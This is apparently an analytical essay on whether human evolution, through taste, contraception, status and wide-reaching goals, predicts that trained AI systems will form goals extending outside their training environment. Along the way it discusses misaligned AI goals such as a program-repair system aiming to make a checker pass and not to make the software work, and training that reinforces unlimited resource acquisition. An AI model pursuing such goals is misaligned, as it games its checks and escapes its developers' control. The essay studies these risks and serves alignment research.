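In one experiment, researchers genetically silenced the neurons. The mice still chose sweet drinks over water, so they hadn't lost their inborn attraction to sweetness. But they never came to prefer sugar to the sweetener, even after long testing.

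In the other, they switched the neurons on artificially. They offered mice cherry and grape drinks and made one flavour sweeter, so the mice mostly drank that one. Then they added to the less sweet drink a drug that activated the brainstem neurons in these genetically modified mice. That drink's share of the animals' choices rose from 18% to 61%. In mice without the genetic change, it rose only from 19% to 21%. The modified mice had come to prefer the less sweet drink, which contained no sugar, because drinking it activated those neurons.

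*Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports a similar route for fat. Researchers still dispute the exact wiring. *Learning of food preferences*, a review of the field, lists several studies in which animals still learned to prefer flavours that came with glucose after surgeons cut the vagus nerve below the diaphragm. It is also unclear how much of this applies to people. A 2026 review, *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, accepts that sweetness and calories can reinforce eating separately in animals, but says this work doesn't establish what determines children's choice of food.

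If people resemble mice in this respect, the standard example of sucralose needs some correction, because the drive for sugar doesn't depend on taste alone. An artificial sweetener satisfies the inborn liking for sweetness, but it doesn't produce the preference that develops after eating sugar. Tan and colleagues think this may be why artificial sweeteners have done so little to reduce people's craving for sugar in more than forty years on the market.

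The gut's check is also a proxy, since a sugar that can't be used as fuel still passes it. The liking for sweetness and the gut sensor both seem to have evolved, but each mouse has to learn which bottle to drink from. The adult preference is therefore partly evolved and partly learned, and the learned part adjusts to a new drink within two days, so taste isn't a simple case of a fixed drive in a changed world.

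### Sex, contraception and children

Contraception is probably the most common example of people acting against natural selection. Selection favoured the desire for sex because it led to children, and contraception lets people satisfy that desire without having them.

The writer Kaj Sotala argues in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* that this account is very incomplete. Sex alone was never enough to produce descendants, because a human baby dies without years of care. Selection therefore also favoured wanting to have children and look after them. Most people still want both. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any, so the other 78% had or wanted them.

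Sotala also points out that people limited their families long before modern contraception. Parents in some foraging societies killed or abandoned babies they couldn't support. Anthropologists working with the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded 141 births, of which 54 ended in infanticide. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp, and they tend to want fewer children than farmers, who can put theirs to work. Sotala argues that people have always weighed children against other things, and that under modern conditions the same weighing leads to small families.

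This is partly right, but infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception. Most parents find it terrible, and it comes after a pregnancy, which is dangerous and uses a lot of energy. Contraception lets people have sex for decades while having few or no children. Even if their desires haven't changed, the effect on fertility is very different.

Small families might still be good for fitness in the long run. Parents with two children can spend more on each, and if those children do well they might have more children of their own. But a woman with four children who each have two has eight grandchildren, and a woman with two children will match her only if each of them has four.

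*When fecundity does not equal fitness* used church registers to follow Finnish families over three generations in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern healthcare. It found evidence of a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children survived and reproduced. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, early work on whether having fewer children increases fitness in industrial societies was mostly theoretical, because researchers needed records that covered several generations.

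In a 2012 study, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson used Swedish records to follow about 14,000 people born between 1915 and 1929, along with their descendants. People who had fewer children had more successful descendants, by measures such as education and income, and the benefit was greatest for families that were already well off. But they also tended to have fewer descendants, because later generations didn't make up for the smaller family.

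Lawson, Makoli and Goodman (2013), in *Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success*, returned to the Swedish records to study siblings. Earlier research had found that people who grow up with many siblings tend to do worse at school and earn less, and that their own descendants are also at a disadvantage. So by having small families, parents gain more education and money for their children. These advantages used to help people leave descendants but apparently no longer do, at least in Sweden.

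More recent studies from other countries suggest the same, although they weren't designed to test it. For a small family to catch up in number of descendants, its children would have to have larger families than other people. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* instead reports that people from small families tend to have fewer children themselves. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds the same in France, though after allowing for social and economic background, the link was only about half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s.

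It seems fair to treat low fertility in industrial countries as a real departure from what would maximise fitness. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, a 2025 review, instead describes it as parents trying to maximise their children's long-term reproductive success, though it notes research that favours having many children and investing less in each. The Swedish study tested this directly, over more generations than almost any other study, and found that small families had lower long-term reproductive success.

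### Was fitness ever the target?

Even so, calling this a failure assumes that selection was aiming at fitness. Sotala thinks that assumption is mistaken, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait.

He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and has 100 moths to start with. One gene controls their colour. It has a pale version, with 120 copies in the group, and a dark version, with 80. The breeder lets all 36 of the palest moths breed, along with three-quarters of the 48 in-between ones and half of the 16 dark ones. If each of these moths passes on 100 copies of the gene, the next generation receives

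- 3,600 + 1,800 = 5,400 copies of the pale version, and
- 1,800 + 800 = 2,600 copies of the dark version.

The fitness of each version is the number of copies afterwards divided by the number before, which gives 5,400/120 = 45 for pale and 2,600/80 = 32.5 for dark. The breeder wanted pale moths, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. The two numbers measure how strongly the breeder's preference favoured pale over dark. Sotala says the equations are the same when birds do the selecting. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports part of this, arguing that under each of four major definitions, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

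Selection doesn't reliably increase average fitness. Sotala gives a textbook example in which some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. At first the tall plants benefit, because their neighbours weaken and leave them more water and nutrients. Eventually every plant has a trunk, and they all shade each other. They put energy into wood that could have gone into fruit, so they leave fewer offspring than the bushes did.

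Sotala concludes that selection favoured many separate traits at different times, including the desires to have sex, to have children and to keep those children safe, and that people have kept these desires remarkably well. He thinks this is weak evidence that an AI would also keep what its training selected for.

The commenter leogao, replying to Sotala's post, accepts most of the biology but doesn't think it supports the conclusion. The breeder could have picked either colour. Birds, however, eat whichever moths are easier to see, so in nature dark moths did better when factories had blackened the cities, and pale ones did better once the air was clean again. If we describe selection as targeting colour, we have to say that the target reversed twice. Survival and reproduction account for the whole episode, which is a good reason to think they are closer to what selection was tracking. Leogao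 adds that the comparison with AI holds even if no new desires appear, as long as old ones persist while their consequences change.

Sotala agreed that a drive will keep operating after its effects no longer match what made it useful. But he rejected the stronger claim that human history gives us strong reason to expect a trained AI's behaviour to become practically unrecognisable from its goal. By this point the two disagreed little about human beings. Both thought that people largely have the drives that selection gave them.

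Jacob Cannell makes a bolder objection in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He argues that humans have done spectacularly well if success is measured by how many copies of human genes exist. On a scale where an ordinary great ape species scores 1, he puts humans at more than 10,000. He adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders had died out, and we don't. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has also argued that people are too quick to say humans have abandoned natural selection.

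The main reply is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes that make a species numerous. One commenter illustrates this with an imaginary gene that lets its carriers have slightly more offspring than the rest of their species, while each copy slightly reduces the number of offspring everyone has. The gene spreads until every animal has it, even if the species dies out as a result. A gene with the reverse effects would disappear, even though it would make the species more numerous. By the relative measure, most people who could afford another child and choose not to have one have lower fitness than they could, however many billions of other people there are.

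Cannell answers that selection also acts on groups and species, so a gene that ruins its species eventually loses. His critic replies that selection between species is much weaker than selection within them, and that it is too easy to see an extreme outcome and conclude that the process was optimizing for it. According to *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, the verdict also depends on which organisms count, and bacteria and trees arguably make up much more of life than people do.

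Cannell is right that humans haven't died out, and it would be misleading to use contraception to suggest that they're about to. But a large population is poor evidence of what people want, because populations grow when fewer children die, whether or not people's desires change. Some people who replied to his post predict that selection will correct low fertility, because people who want more children will have more of them and pass the tendency on. This is possible because parents' and children's family sizes are linked, but culture can change much faster than genes, and the weakening of that link in France suggests that parents' influence isn't fixed.

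### What the drives are still about

None of this settles how much of the world these drives concern. A person's appetite for sugar is about what goes into their own mouth and stomach, whether selection was aiming at fitness and missed or was never aiming at anything.

The appetite for sweetness now has new triggers, such as sucralose, and new means of satisfaction, some of them on a very large scale. A can of cola may contain sugar from another continent, and many people had to cooperate to get it to the shop. But the drinker doesn't usually care where the sugar came from or how it got there. If the drive itself had widened, people would want something like as much sweetness as possible in the world, whoever tasted it, and hardly anyone seems to want that.

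Appetite also has an upper limit, though food companies may have raised it. Participants in Hall's trial were offered about 5,400 kcal of ultra-processed food and snacks each day, and they overate but stopped at about 3,000. A person who has had enough to eat gains very little from controlling more food, so appetite is a bad model for a goal that always gives a reason to gather more resources.

The object of sexual desire is, similarly, as close as it ever was. The beetle on the bottle is trying to mate with an object directly beneath him, as he would with a female. Pornography gives people new triggers for desire, and contraception gives them a new way to have sex while avoiding pregnancy. A dating app can introduce someone to a partner in another city, farther away than most of our ancestors would have travelled to find one, but the two usually still want to meet in person.

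The desire for children reaches further, since parents care about what will happen to their children over decades, and often after their own deaths. But this was already true in the ancestral environment, where a child who lost its parents' care was unlikely to survive. A parent today may worry about a daughter working in Australia, much farther away than a forager's daughter could have gone, but this is the same worry about the same daughter after she has moved.

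Cannell mentions a harder case, the old nobility, with its talk of bloodlines and legacies. A duke who arranged his estates to benefit heirs two hundred years in the future had a goal about distant events, and it seems to have grown at least partly out of caring about his children. But he probably also cared about his family's standing, and it is hard to say which of the two made him plan so far ahead.

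Leaving such people aside, taste and sex support premise 2 only in its weaker sense. They show that drives can keep working in a world full of things that selection never tested, sometimes with bad results for fitness. If an AI system resembled people in this respect alone, it might respond to strange new versions of whatever it had learned to want in its sandbox and find new ways of getting it, but it would still want to get it in the sandbox and soon.

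## Status and goals of worldwide scope

The desire for approval seems more likely than appetite to have expanded to cover more of the world. In an example from Ngo and colleagues, humans evolved to want the approval of their own band and now also seek it from distant strangers and later generations.

This is an example of what Ngo and colleagues call a broadly-scoped goal, one that applies to long periods, large scales, many kinds of task or unprecedented situations. They also consider a goal broader if it still applies where someone could achieve it to an extreme extent, or could affect it only with low probability. A singer with 100 million followers has more admirers than any ancestor could have had, so her goal is broad in this sense. It may still be local, though, if a full stadium and a rising follower count are enough to satisfy her.

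The wish to be remembered after death is harder to treat as local. A novelist who hopes people will read her in 200 years will never find out whether they do. She may enjoy imagining it, but if the enjoyment were all she wanted, a convincing false promise would serve her just as well. This wish does not depend on modern technology, since the Roman poet Horace boasted around 23 BC that his poems were a monument more lasting than bronze.

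So at least some people want approval from far more people than they will ever meet. Whether this supports the argument about AI depends on what the desire was originally for and why it spread.

### Status and reproduction

If the desire for approval is a proxy drive, people whom others admired should have tended to leave more descendants. The best evidence concerns men's social status. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) defines status as relative access to contested resources within a group, particularly other members' deference or admiration. Men can gain status through dominance, the ability to harm others, or through prestige, the ability to benefit them. Approval is closer to prestige, though prestige and dominance are hard to separate in practice.

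Von Rueden and Jaeggi combined 288 results from 46 studies. Some studies measured status by strength or size, and others by hunting skill, wealth or political influence. The studies measured reproductive success by, for example, the number of wives, births or surviving children. The overall association was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.31. These figures are Fisher's Z values, which at this size are almost the same as ordinary correlations. Squaring 0.19 suggests that status accounts for less than 4% of the variation in men's reproduction.

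The corresponding figure for other male primates is 0.80, equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. The primate figure covers only mating success, so the two aren't fully comparable, but status does seem to matter much less for human reproduction. A weak association can still drive selection if it lasts for enough generations.

It is less certain whether the link between status and reproduction lasted. For most of human history people lived by foraging, and many foraging bands make decisions by consensus and join forces against anyone who tries to dominate them. Status might therefore have had little effect on reproduction until farming made some men much richer than others. Von Rueden and Jaeggi tested this and found associations between status and reproduction of 0.18 among foragers, 0.17 among people who cultivate gardens, 0.18 among farmers with ploughs or similar technology,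 and 0.29 among herders. The differences weren't significant, and the figure for herders comes from only 15 results. Today's foragers are an imperfect guide to our ancestors, but if being left with poor land has made them more egalitarian, the link may once have been stronger.

Two studies of individual societies show more directly that the good opinion of neighbours can help a man have more wives or surviving children. *Polygyny without wealth* reports that among the BaYaka, Central African foragers who accumulate no material wealth, a man's popularity in a gift-giving game predicted whether he had more than one wife. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that prestigious men among the Tsimane of Bolivia have more children within marriage than other men of their age, and fewer of those children die. Dominant men also have more children, but their children do not have a lower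 death rate.

However, status doesn't increase reproductive success everywhere. Yanomamö warriors in the Amazon had more surviving children than other men, while Waorani warriors, who lived in a similar way, did not. Nearly all of this evidence is about men. Women compete for status too, and von Rueden and Jaeggi leave open how women's reasons may differ from men's.

What earns status also varies. Tsimane men gain prestige by hunting and speaking well, but now also by knowing how to deal with markets and find their way around town. The drive for status seems closer to a desire to be good at whatever the people around you admire than to a desire for hunting or any other specific achievement, so it leaves a lot for each person to learn.

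In industrial societies, richer men still tend to have more children. *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing* (Kolk, 2023) used Swedish registers to add up income from age 20 to 60 for people born from 1940 to 1970. Men with higher incomes had more children in every cohort. For women, the relationship gradually changed from negative to positive. *High income men have high value as long-term mates in the U.S* (Hopcroft, 2021) found that high-income men had an advantage in long-term relationships in a US sample of 55,281 people.

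Income may matter more than it used to. The Institute for Family Studies' *More Babies for the Rich* reports research in which income explained 2.5% of the variation in whether American men born between 1890 and 1910 had ever married by late middle age, but around 20% for men born in 1973. In N-IUSSP's *Income and fertility*, Kolk speculates that a positive link between income and fertility will appear in more countries this century.

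The pattern is less clear elsewhere. In Japan, *Salaries, degrees, and babies* finds that male graduates were more likely to have children in every cohort except the oldest, but they clearly had more children in total only in the cohort born from 1956 to 1960. Female graduates born between 1956 and 1970 had fewer children than other women, but those born from 1971 to 1975 did not. Status can also make less difference when most families are the same size. Stulp, Sear and colleagues (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II*, studied a US cohort born from 1957 to 1964. Among white Americans, two-child families were about twice as common as a model of random births predicted, which suggests a social norm of having two children.

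Status therefore differs from sex, where contraception has separated the drive from its usual result. For men, at least, status and fertility are still somewhat correlated. But all these studies compare people within one society, mostly by income or education. None shows that wanting the admiration of people on other continents, or of people not yet born, has helped anyone leave descendants.

### How far most people's concern reaches

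Some people spend their whole lives trying to influence the entire world, as Ngo wrote, but research on how people value the future, large numbers and distant strangers suggests they are a minority.

People usually discount future money heavily. In a 1981 study, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would need later to make up for not receiving $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. These answers might reflect doubts about being paid, so they are only indirect evidence about concern for future people.

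Questions about saving lives are more relevant. In 1994 the economists Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney reported surveys of about 3,000 American households. For the median respondent, saving one person today was as good as saving six people in 25 years or 45 people in 100 years. If the yearly discount rate implied by the 100-year answer held for 500 years, one life today would be worth about 185 million lives 500 years from now. Hardly anyone would endorse that trade if asked directly. The psychologist Shane Frederick later found that answers depended greatly on the wording of the question, and some wordings produced little preference for the present generation.

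People are also surprisingly insensitive to the number of lives saved. In a study by William Desvousges and colleagues, separate groups said how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In 1997, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found something similar with human lives. Participants said how many people a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease threatened 15,000 people, but 100,000 if it threatened 290,000. Respondents seem to have cared about the proportion saved as well as the number.

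In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported an experiment in which people in the United States could give away some of the $5 they had just earned. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans gave $1.14. People can care about a stranger thousands of miles away, but these donors gave more when they read about one named child than when they read about millions of people.

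In practice, people give mostly to causes closer to home. Of the roughly $557 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2023, about 5% went to international affairs organisations, according to the annual report *Giving USA*. Some religious groups also spend money abroad, so the true share is higher. Far fewer people organise their lives around worldwide aims. By 2025 about 10,000 people had signed a pledge run by the charity Giving What We Can to donate at least a tenth of their income to the organisations they think do most good. This count leaves out many diplomats, missionaries, scientists and campaigners, but even a thousand times as many people would be only about one in 800 of the world's population.

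Some people therefore do have goals of worldwide scope, but few make one the main aim of their lives. Weaker forms are common, as with the people who gave to Rokia. An explanation of why human goals widen should also explain why they widen so little in most people.

### Concepts that stretch

Ngo himself argued that goals extend along with the concepts that frame them. His example was the person taken out of a simulation who still wants good food and close friends. In his version, the real world is quite similar to the simulated one, so most of the person's old concepts still apply.

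The thought experiment is a persuasive argument that goals can carry over from a simulation to the real world. Your concept of a meal would fit real meals as well as simulated ones, and it would be very odd to lose interest in dinner on learning that all your previous dinners had been simulated. But you would still want the dinner for yourself, and you would want friends you could talk to, so both goals would be about as local as before.

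Moving a goal in this way could still matter a great deal for an AI system. A system that wanted coins in a game might want real coins after its developers connected it to a bank. But in Ngo's story, someone has already taken you out of the simulation. If you were inside it and learned of the real world, you might be curious about that world but content with the friends you had. So we can't tell from the story whether a system in a sandbox would care about anything outside it.

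Ngo and colleagues cite InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, as a real example of a concept generalising. The model learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed instructions in French. The researchers take this to suggest that it had learned some general representation of obedience, and they think more advanced systems might apply such a goal to longer and more ambitious tasks than any in training. But the French instructions were a new trigger, and the task ended once the model answered, so a goal about distant events would require a further step.

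Whether a desire widens in scope may depend on how its object is defined. A person's desire to taste sweetness can extend to new sweeteners, but not to what other people taste. The desire to be well thought of can extend to any number of people, including those who live far away or aren't yet born. This could explain why the desire for approval has widened while appetite hasn't, even though the same brain has both. It also means that predicting how far an AI's goals will extend depends on details that may be hard to discover. A system trained to repair programs might want a particular checker to report a pass, or it might want software to work, and only the second goal could widen much.

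Stretching concepts can't be the full explanation, though. Nearly every adult knows that billions of other people have needs like their own. If understanding the concept of a person were enough to widen concern, most adults would care about those billions, and they mostly don't. Perhaps their feelings have to widen too. The brain may learn to respond to distress in people who are present, and then respond in the same way to a vivid thought about someone who isn't. This would fit the larger donations to Rokia, whose story is easier to picture than a statistic. An AI system rewarded only for its visible behavior might have no equivalent of this response, even if its concept of a person were as good as ours.

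### A drive for influence

People might also have large ambitions because selection favoured an insatiable desire for influence. Someone with this desire in a band of 30 wants to lead the band, and in a country of 300 million may want to lead the country. The drive can be the same in both places, in which case it hasn't generalised and there are just more people to influence.

Such a drive could plausibly have evolved. After a certain amount of food, more does a person little good, but more power sometimes continued to bring more children. Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that the reproductive benefits of status were greatest in early states and empires, where rulers could control access to large numbers of women. Geneticists have traced some common lineages of the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, to powerful rulers such as Genghis Khan. So wanting to conquer distant peoples did occasionally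 lead to more children for the conqueror, regardless of what happened to those peoples in later centuries.

Very few men have ever been emperors, and states have existed for only a few thousand years. If high ambition had generally become more rewarding, status and reproduction might be more strongly linked among farmers than among foragers, but von Rueden and Jaeggi didn't find this. They suggest that this may be because they looked for a steady increase in reproduction with status, while the large gains went to those at the very top. Selection may also have favoured restraint, since foragers often turn on people who demand too much. An unlimited drive for influence is plausible, but the link between status and reproduction is not evidence for one.

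Ngo himself raised the drive for power as a complication. He also pointed out that humanity took over the planet through many small, short-range ambitions. Enough farmers each clearing one more field will turn a continent into farmland, even if none of them is trying to. Worldwide effects can therefore come from people without worldwide goals, which removes much of the apparent evidence for such goals.

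If influence is the explanation, human history gives developers no general reason to expect a capable learner's goals to widen. They should instead check whether training rewards accumulating something without limit. A checker that gives a reward of 1 for a repaired program and 0 for a broken one does not do this on any single task. But Ngo and colleagues note that many real-world tasks require resources, so training on a range of tasks might consistently reinforce a goal of acquiring them. They compare this with the way people came to want approval. Such a goal would also tend to be useful after training, for much the same reasons as during it.

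Even then, the system would have to recognise resources outside the sandbox as the sort of thing it pursues. A system that learned to hoard gold in a game might not pursue money. An unlimited drive can therefore explain why a system would never stop seeking more, but whether that drive extends to the outside world also depends on the system's concepts.

### Wide concerns that people learn from others

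Wide concerns may also come from culture, as people persuade each other within their own lifetimes to care about more of the world. The abolition of slavery is one example. For most of recorded history, people lived with slavery and few condemned it outright. Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, condemned it in a sermon in the late fourth century, but no mass movement followed.

In 1787 British campaigners founded a national committee against the slave trade. Five years later Parliament received 519 petitions on the subject, with about 390,000 signatures. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed a law to end slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833. Most of the signers had almost certainly never seen a Caribbean plantation, and many had little to gain from ending the trade.

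The petitioners had heard arguments and testimony that their grandparents hadn't, including the autobiography of Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved. They had also seen a printed plan showing how tightly traders packed people into a ship. A popular pottery medallion showed a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" Natural selection can't have changed human drives much in 46 years, and the concept of a human being wasn't new to the petitioners.

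The medallion's question was an argument for applying to a stranger a concept that people already applied at home. So the cultural explanation overlaps with Ngo's, and persuasion may be how people usually come to extend a concept. Gregory's sermon suggests that one person can do this with little help from others, but the 1,400 years that followed suggest that this is rare.

Persuasion also seems to work only when it appeals to an existing drive. Successful causes appeal to compassion, anger at injustice, pride or the wish to belong, and nobody has persuaded millions of people to care about the number of pebbles on the seabed. The same drives can support narrower aims. Nationalists and conquerors have taught people to devote their lives to causes that covered large territories, with little concern for most of the people living there.

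For AI, this explanation makes the training material very important. A system that learned everything it knows by playing one closed game would encounter no arguments for caring about anything else, so its goals should mostly be about that game. A language model, however, is trained on an enormous amount of human writing before it enters a sandbox, including many arguments for worldwide and long-term aims. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that such models represent the goals of the people whose writing they imitate. A model can represent a goal without having it, but it at least wouldn't have to invent worldwide goals for itself. Developers may also teach a model such goals on purpose.

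### Telling the explanations apart

These causes are usually mixed together in a single person. A scientist who works on malaria may have a concept of human suffering that covers every country, a strong wish for a Nobel Prize, and a teacher who convinced her that the disease could be beaten. Her career fits all three explanations, so we can't tell from it which mattered most.

A drive for personal influence should make people want credit, so it doesn't easily explain why some people give large sums anonymously to help strangers. It better explains the desire for posthumous fame, because a good name can help a person's children. Von Rueden and Jaeggi mention that a father's social connections can help his grown children gain status, so caring about one's reputation after death may have had some value even in a small band. But that would be a reason to care what the children's neighbours think,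 and it wouldn't explain why Horace hoped for readers in distant lands.

The cultural explanation best fits the timing of abolition, and it can account for why few people have worldwide aims, since not everyone hears the arguments or accepts them. It explains less well why people readily gave money to a girl in Mali after reading a short description, without needing moral arguments to persuade them. But they had all grown up in a society where charities constantly ask for help for distant children, so even this reaction may be partly learned.

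No experiment has separated these influences in people, and it is hard to see how one could. Researchers would have to raise some children without any teaching about the wider world, and others without a desire for status. They have much more control over AI systems. They could train similar systems with and without human text, and with limited and unlimited rewards, and then see which developed goals that extended beyond the training environment.

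Premise 3 of the argument from human evolution was that the cause of the worldwide scope of some human goals is general to capable learners. The premise is most secure if concepts extend to the whole world without any further cause, but that explanation fits worst with most people's limited concern. If the cause is a special drive for influence, the premise fails, except for systems whose training rewards something similar. If the cause is culture, the premise applies mainly to learners that take in other people's arguments. The evidence best supports some combination, in which general concepts make a wider goal possible and either teaching or an insatiable drive leads someone to adopt it. A language model trained on human writing has the concepts and has been trained on the arguments, so the human case gives more reason to expect wide goals from it than from a system trained only to play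 a game.

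## Natural selection and gradient-based training compared

Even if human goals widened for reasons that apply to any capable learner, gradient-based training could differ from natural selection in a way that keeps an AI system's goals narrow. Critics of the comparison have pointed to several differences, but most of these critics were answering Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that developers won't get the goals they train for. A difference can be a good argument against that conclusion without being a reason to expect narrow goals.

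### What selection edits

Natural selection changes which genes are common. Genes help build a brain, which then learns from experience. Selection therefore influences what an adult wants only through the learning equipment the adult was born with. Gradient-based training, by contrast, directly changes the weights of the network that will be used.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope compares the pace of natural selection with that of learning in the brain. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while selection takes one step. In most species, what the brain learned is lost when the animal dies. Pope calls this bi-level optimisation because a slow outer process shapes a much faster inner one. He thinks no sensible developer would copy it, since nearly all the effort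 goes into learners that soon die.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu apply the same difference to goals in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They argue that selection can shape particular motives only coarsely, because the genome contains far less information than the brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. They compare selection to training an algorithm that then trains a network. That network might well pick up habits that nobody could have predicted from the score used to train the algorithm, but we could infer little from this about a network that developers train directly.

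The difference explains fairly well why people don't pursue inclusive fitness, a concept no ancestral human had. Pope adds that selection can only act on differences between individuals, and without the concept, nobody could value fitness slightly more than their neighbours did.

Developers can't read a network's goals in its weights, but Pope argues that they don't need to. He calls gradient-based training a white-box method because it uses the system's internals to calculate each change. A black-box method tries out variants and keeps the ones that score well. Pope thinks white-box methods give better control, even when the person using them doesn't know how the system works.

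This is a good argument about anything that affects the score. But if a concern for what happens after the episode doesn't change the reward, the slope of the score in that direction is zero, so gradients neither create the concern nor remove it. Natural selection likewise doesn't act on a desire that has no effect on how many descendants anyone has. Finer editing therefore helps developers get the goal they intended where departures from it change the score in training, but it doesn't directly limit how far the goal reaches.

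The human drive for status leaves a lot for each person to learn, which may be why it can extend to a worldwide audience. A network trained directly on one task might learn a more specific goal that extends less easily to new things. This is speculative, since the network could also learn a vague goal that happened to work.

The contrast is also less sharp than it was when Pope wrote. Some language models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a commenter on his essay asked whether this was a step back towards bi-level optimisation. A model that works out new methods during a task does some learning of its own within the larger training process. But developers still adjust the model's weights directly, which natural selection could never do to a brain.

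### New brains in a new environment

When developers move an AI system from a sandbox to the outside world, the same trained system operates in new conditions. Someone born in Chicago in 1990, by contrast, never lived in a foraging band, and their brain has learned from modern surroundings since birth. Pope therefore describes ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs. They started from much the same genes but learned from different experiences, so it is hardly surprising that they behave differently. Matthew Barnett, one of the three Mechanize writers, had already used this point in 2024 in a general criticism of analogies for AI risk.

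The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He thought Pope's description dismissed everything evolution had contributed and made the outcome depend entirely on the brain's learning process and what it learned from. Mowshowitz saw little reason to feel reassured if the results depend so heavily on those details, because developers will keep training more capable systems on new data with new techniques. Pope found this baffling, because he couldn't see where else a system's goals would come from.

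Pope's description fits some drives better than others. A newborn baby already dislikes bitter tastes, and the jewel beetle didn't have to learn what a female looks like. In these cases, genes carried an old drive into a new environment. Status and moral concern depend much more on what a person learns, so it makes more sense to treat a modern person's version of them as the product of a new training run.

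This is a serious problem for the argument that goals will reach outside a sandbox, because the human goals with the widest reach are mostly learned. The British petitioners against the slave trade had read about slavery and seen pictures of it. A malaria scientist grew up with maps, news reports and charity appeals. Both already had information about distant strangers when they formed their goals. They resemble an AI system trained on material about the whole world more than one that learned its goals inside a sandbox and was then released.

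A better human test would be to study people who grew up knowing only a small community and later entered a much larger one. People who leave remote villages or closed religious groups roughly fit this description. If their concerns widened, though, it would be hard to tell whether their old goals had extended to the larger community or new acquaintances had taught them different ones.

### Sparse and frequent feedback

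A whole life gives natural selection little more than a count of descendants, which depends heavily on luck. Gradient-based training can score a system on many attempts in a day and adjust it after each batch.

In a discussion of an earlier essay by Pope, one commenter suggested that human learning has hit its target rather well if the target was the things that contributed to fitness, such as cooperation and a taste for sugary food, rather than fitness itself. Another replied that this amounts to choosing easier targets until you find one you can hit. Evolution produced drives toward imperfect proxies, presumably because fitness itself was too difficult to target. It also had millions or billions of attempts, with little chance that a failed one would cause a global catastrophe.

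The first commenter, who was optimistic about AI, answered that fitness is an unusually hard target because its results are rare and many arrive after the agent is dead. Food, sex, love and revenge give people feedback repeatedly during their lives, so we should expect evolution to have used desires for such things, which are easy to learn. The commenter concluded that human evolution suggests it should be easy to give AI systems the goals we want.

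Feedback in AI training isn't always frequent either. In the software example, the checker reports only once, when the episode ends. If the system took 5,000 steps to repair the program, a pass or fail provides at most one bit of information about all of them. Training then has to compare many attempts to identify which steps helped. This is still much faster than waiting for another generation of people, but the feedback on any single step is poor.

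The critic also asked about far-reaching goals, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who seems to care about avoiding "astronomical waste", the loss of enormous value if humanity never makes good use of the resources in space. Nobody gets repeated feedback on that outcome during their life. The optimist answered that such goals come from ideas people developed and passed on over thousands of years, and that developers could instil them in AI much more easily by training it to imitate the human thinking that produces them.

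If that is right, frequent feedback makes nearby goals easy to learn, while the most distant goals depend on reasoning and on ideas from other people. But quick rewards don't prevent distant goals, since people who care about the next thousand years have also been learning all their lives from rewards such as food and company.

### Selective breeding

Developers choose the data an AI system learns from and the behaviour they reward, whereas nobody chose the traits that natural selection favoured in humans. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano therefore suggested in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that animal breeding would be a better comparison. He thought that people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way across the current range of human behaviour. He expected a careful breeding programme, run by the smartest of the friendly people,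 could keep working at levels well above current human abilities, though it might plausibly break down very far above them.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* uses dogs to develop the comparison. Over roughly ten thousand years with humans, dogs have developed smaller adrenal glands than wolves, less of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The essay argues that gradient-based training should work even better than breeding, because a breeder has to wait for useful variation to appear, while training computes a change to every weight.

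Pope made a related point about the human taste for ice cream in *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). Selection couldn't act against that taste in an environment with no ice cream, but developers who dislike something an AI system does can include that behaviour in training and penalise it.

Developers first have to notice the trait, however. A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, giving a personal view, illustrated this with the colour of tigers. Tigers are bright orange because many of their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see, and it didn't matter that animals with different eyes would find them conspicuous. Similarly, training could leave an AI system with an important trait that none of the developers' tests measure.

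The staff member also pointed out that breeders start with an animal whose main traits they already know. A dog breeder can only get a slightly different dog. Even so, breeding pugs and bulldogs for their faces also gave the dogs breathing problems. An AI network starts from random weights, so developers have less reason to assume that the traits they aren't selecting for will stay normal.

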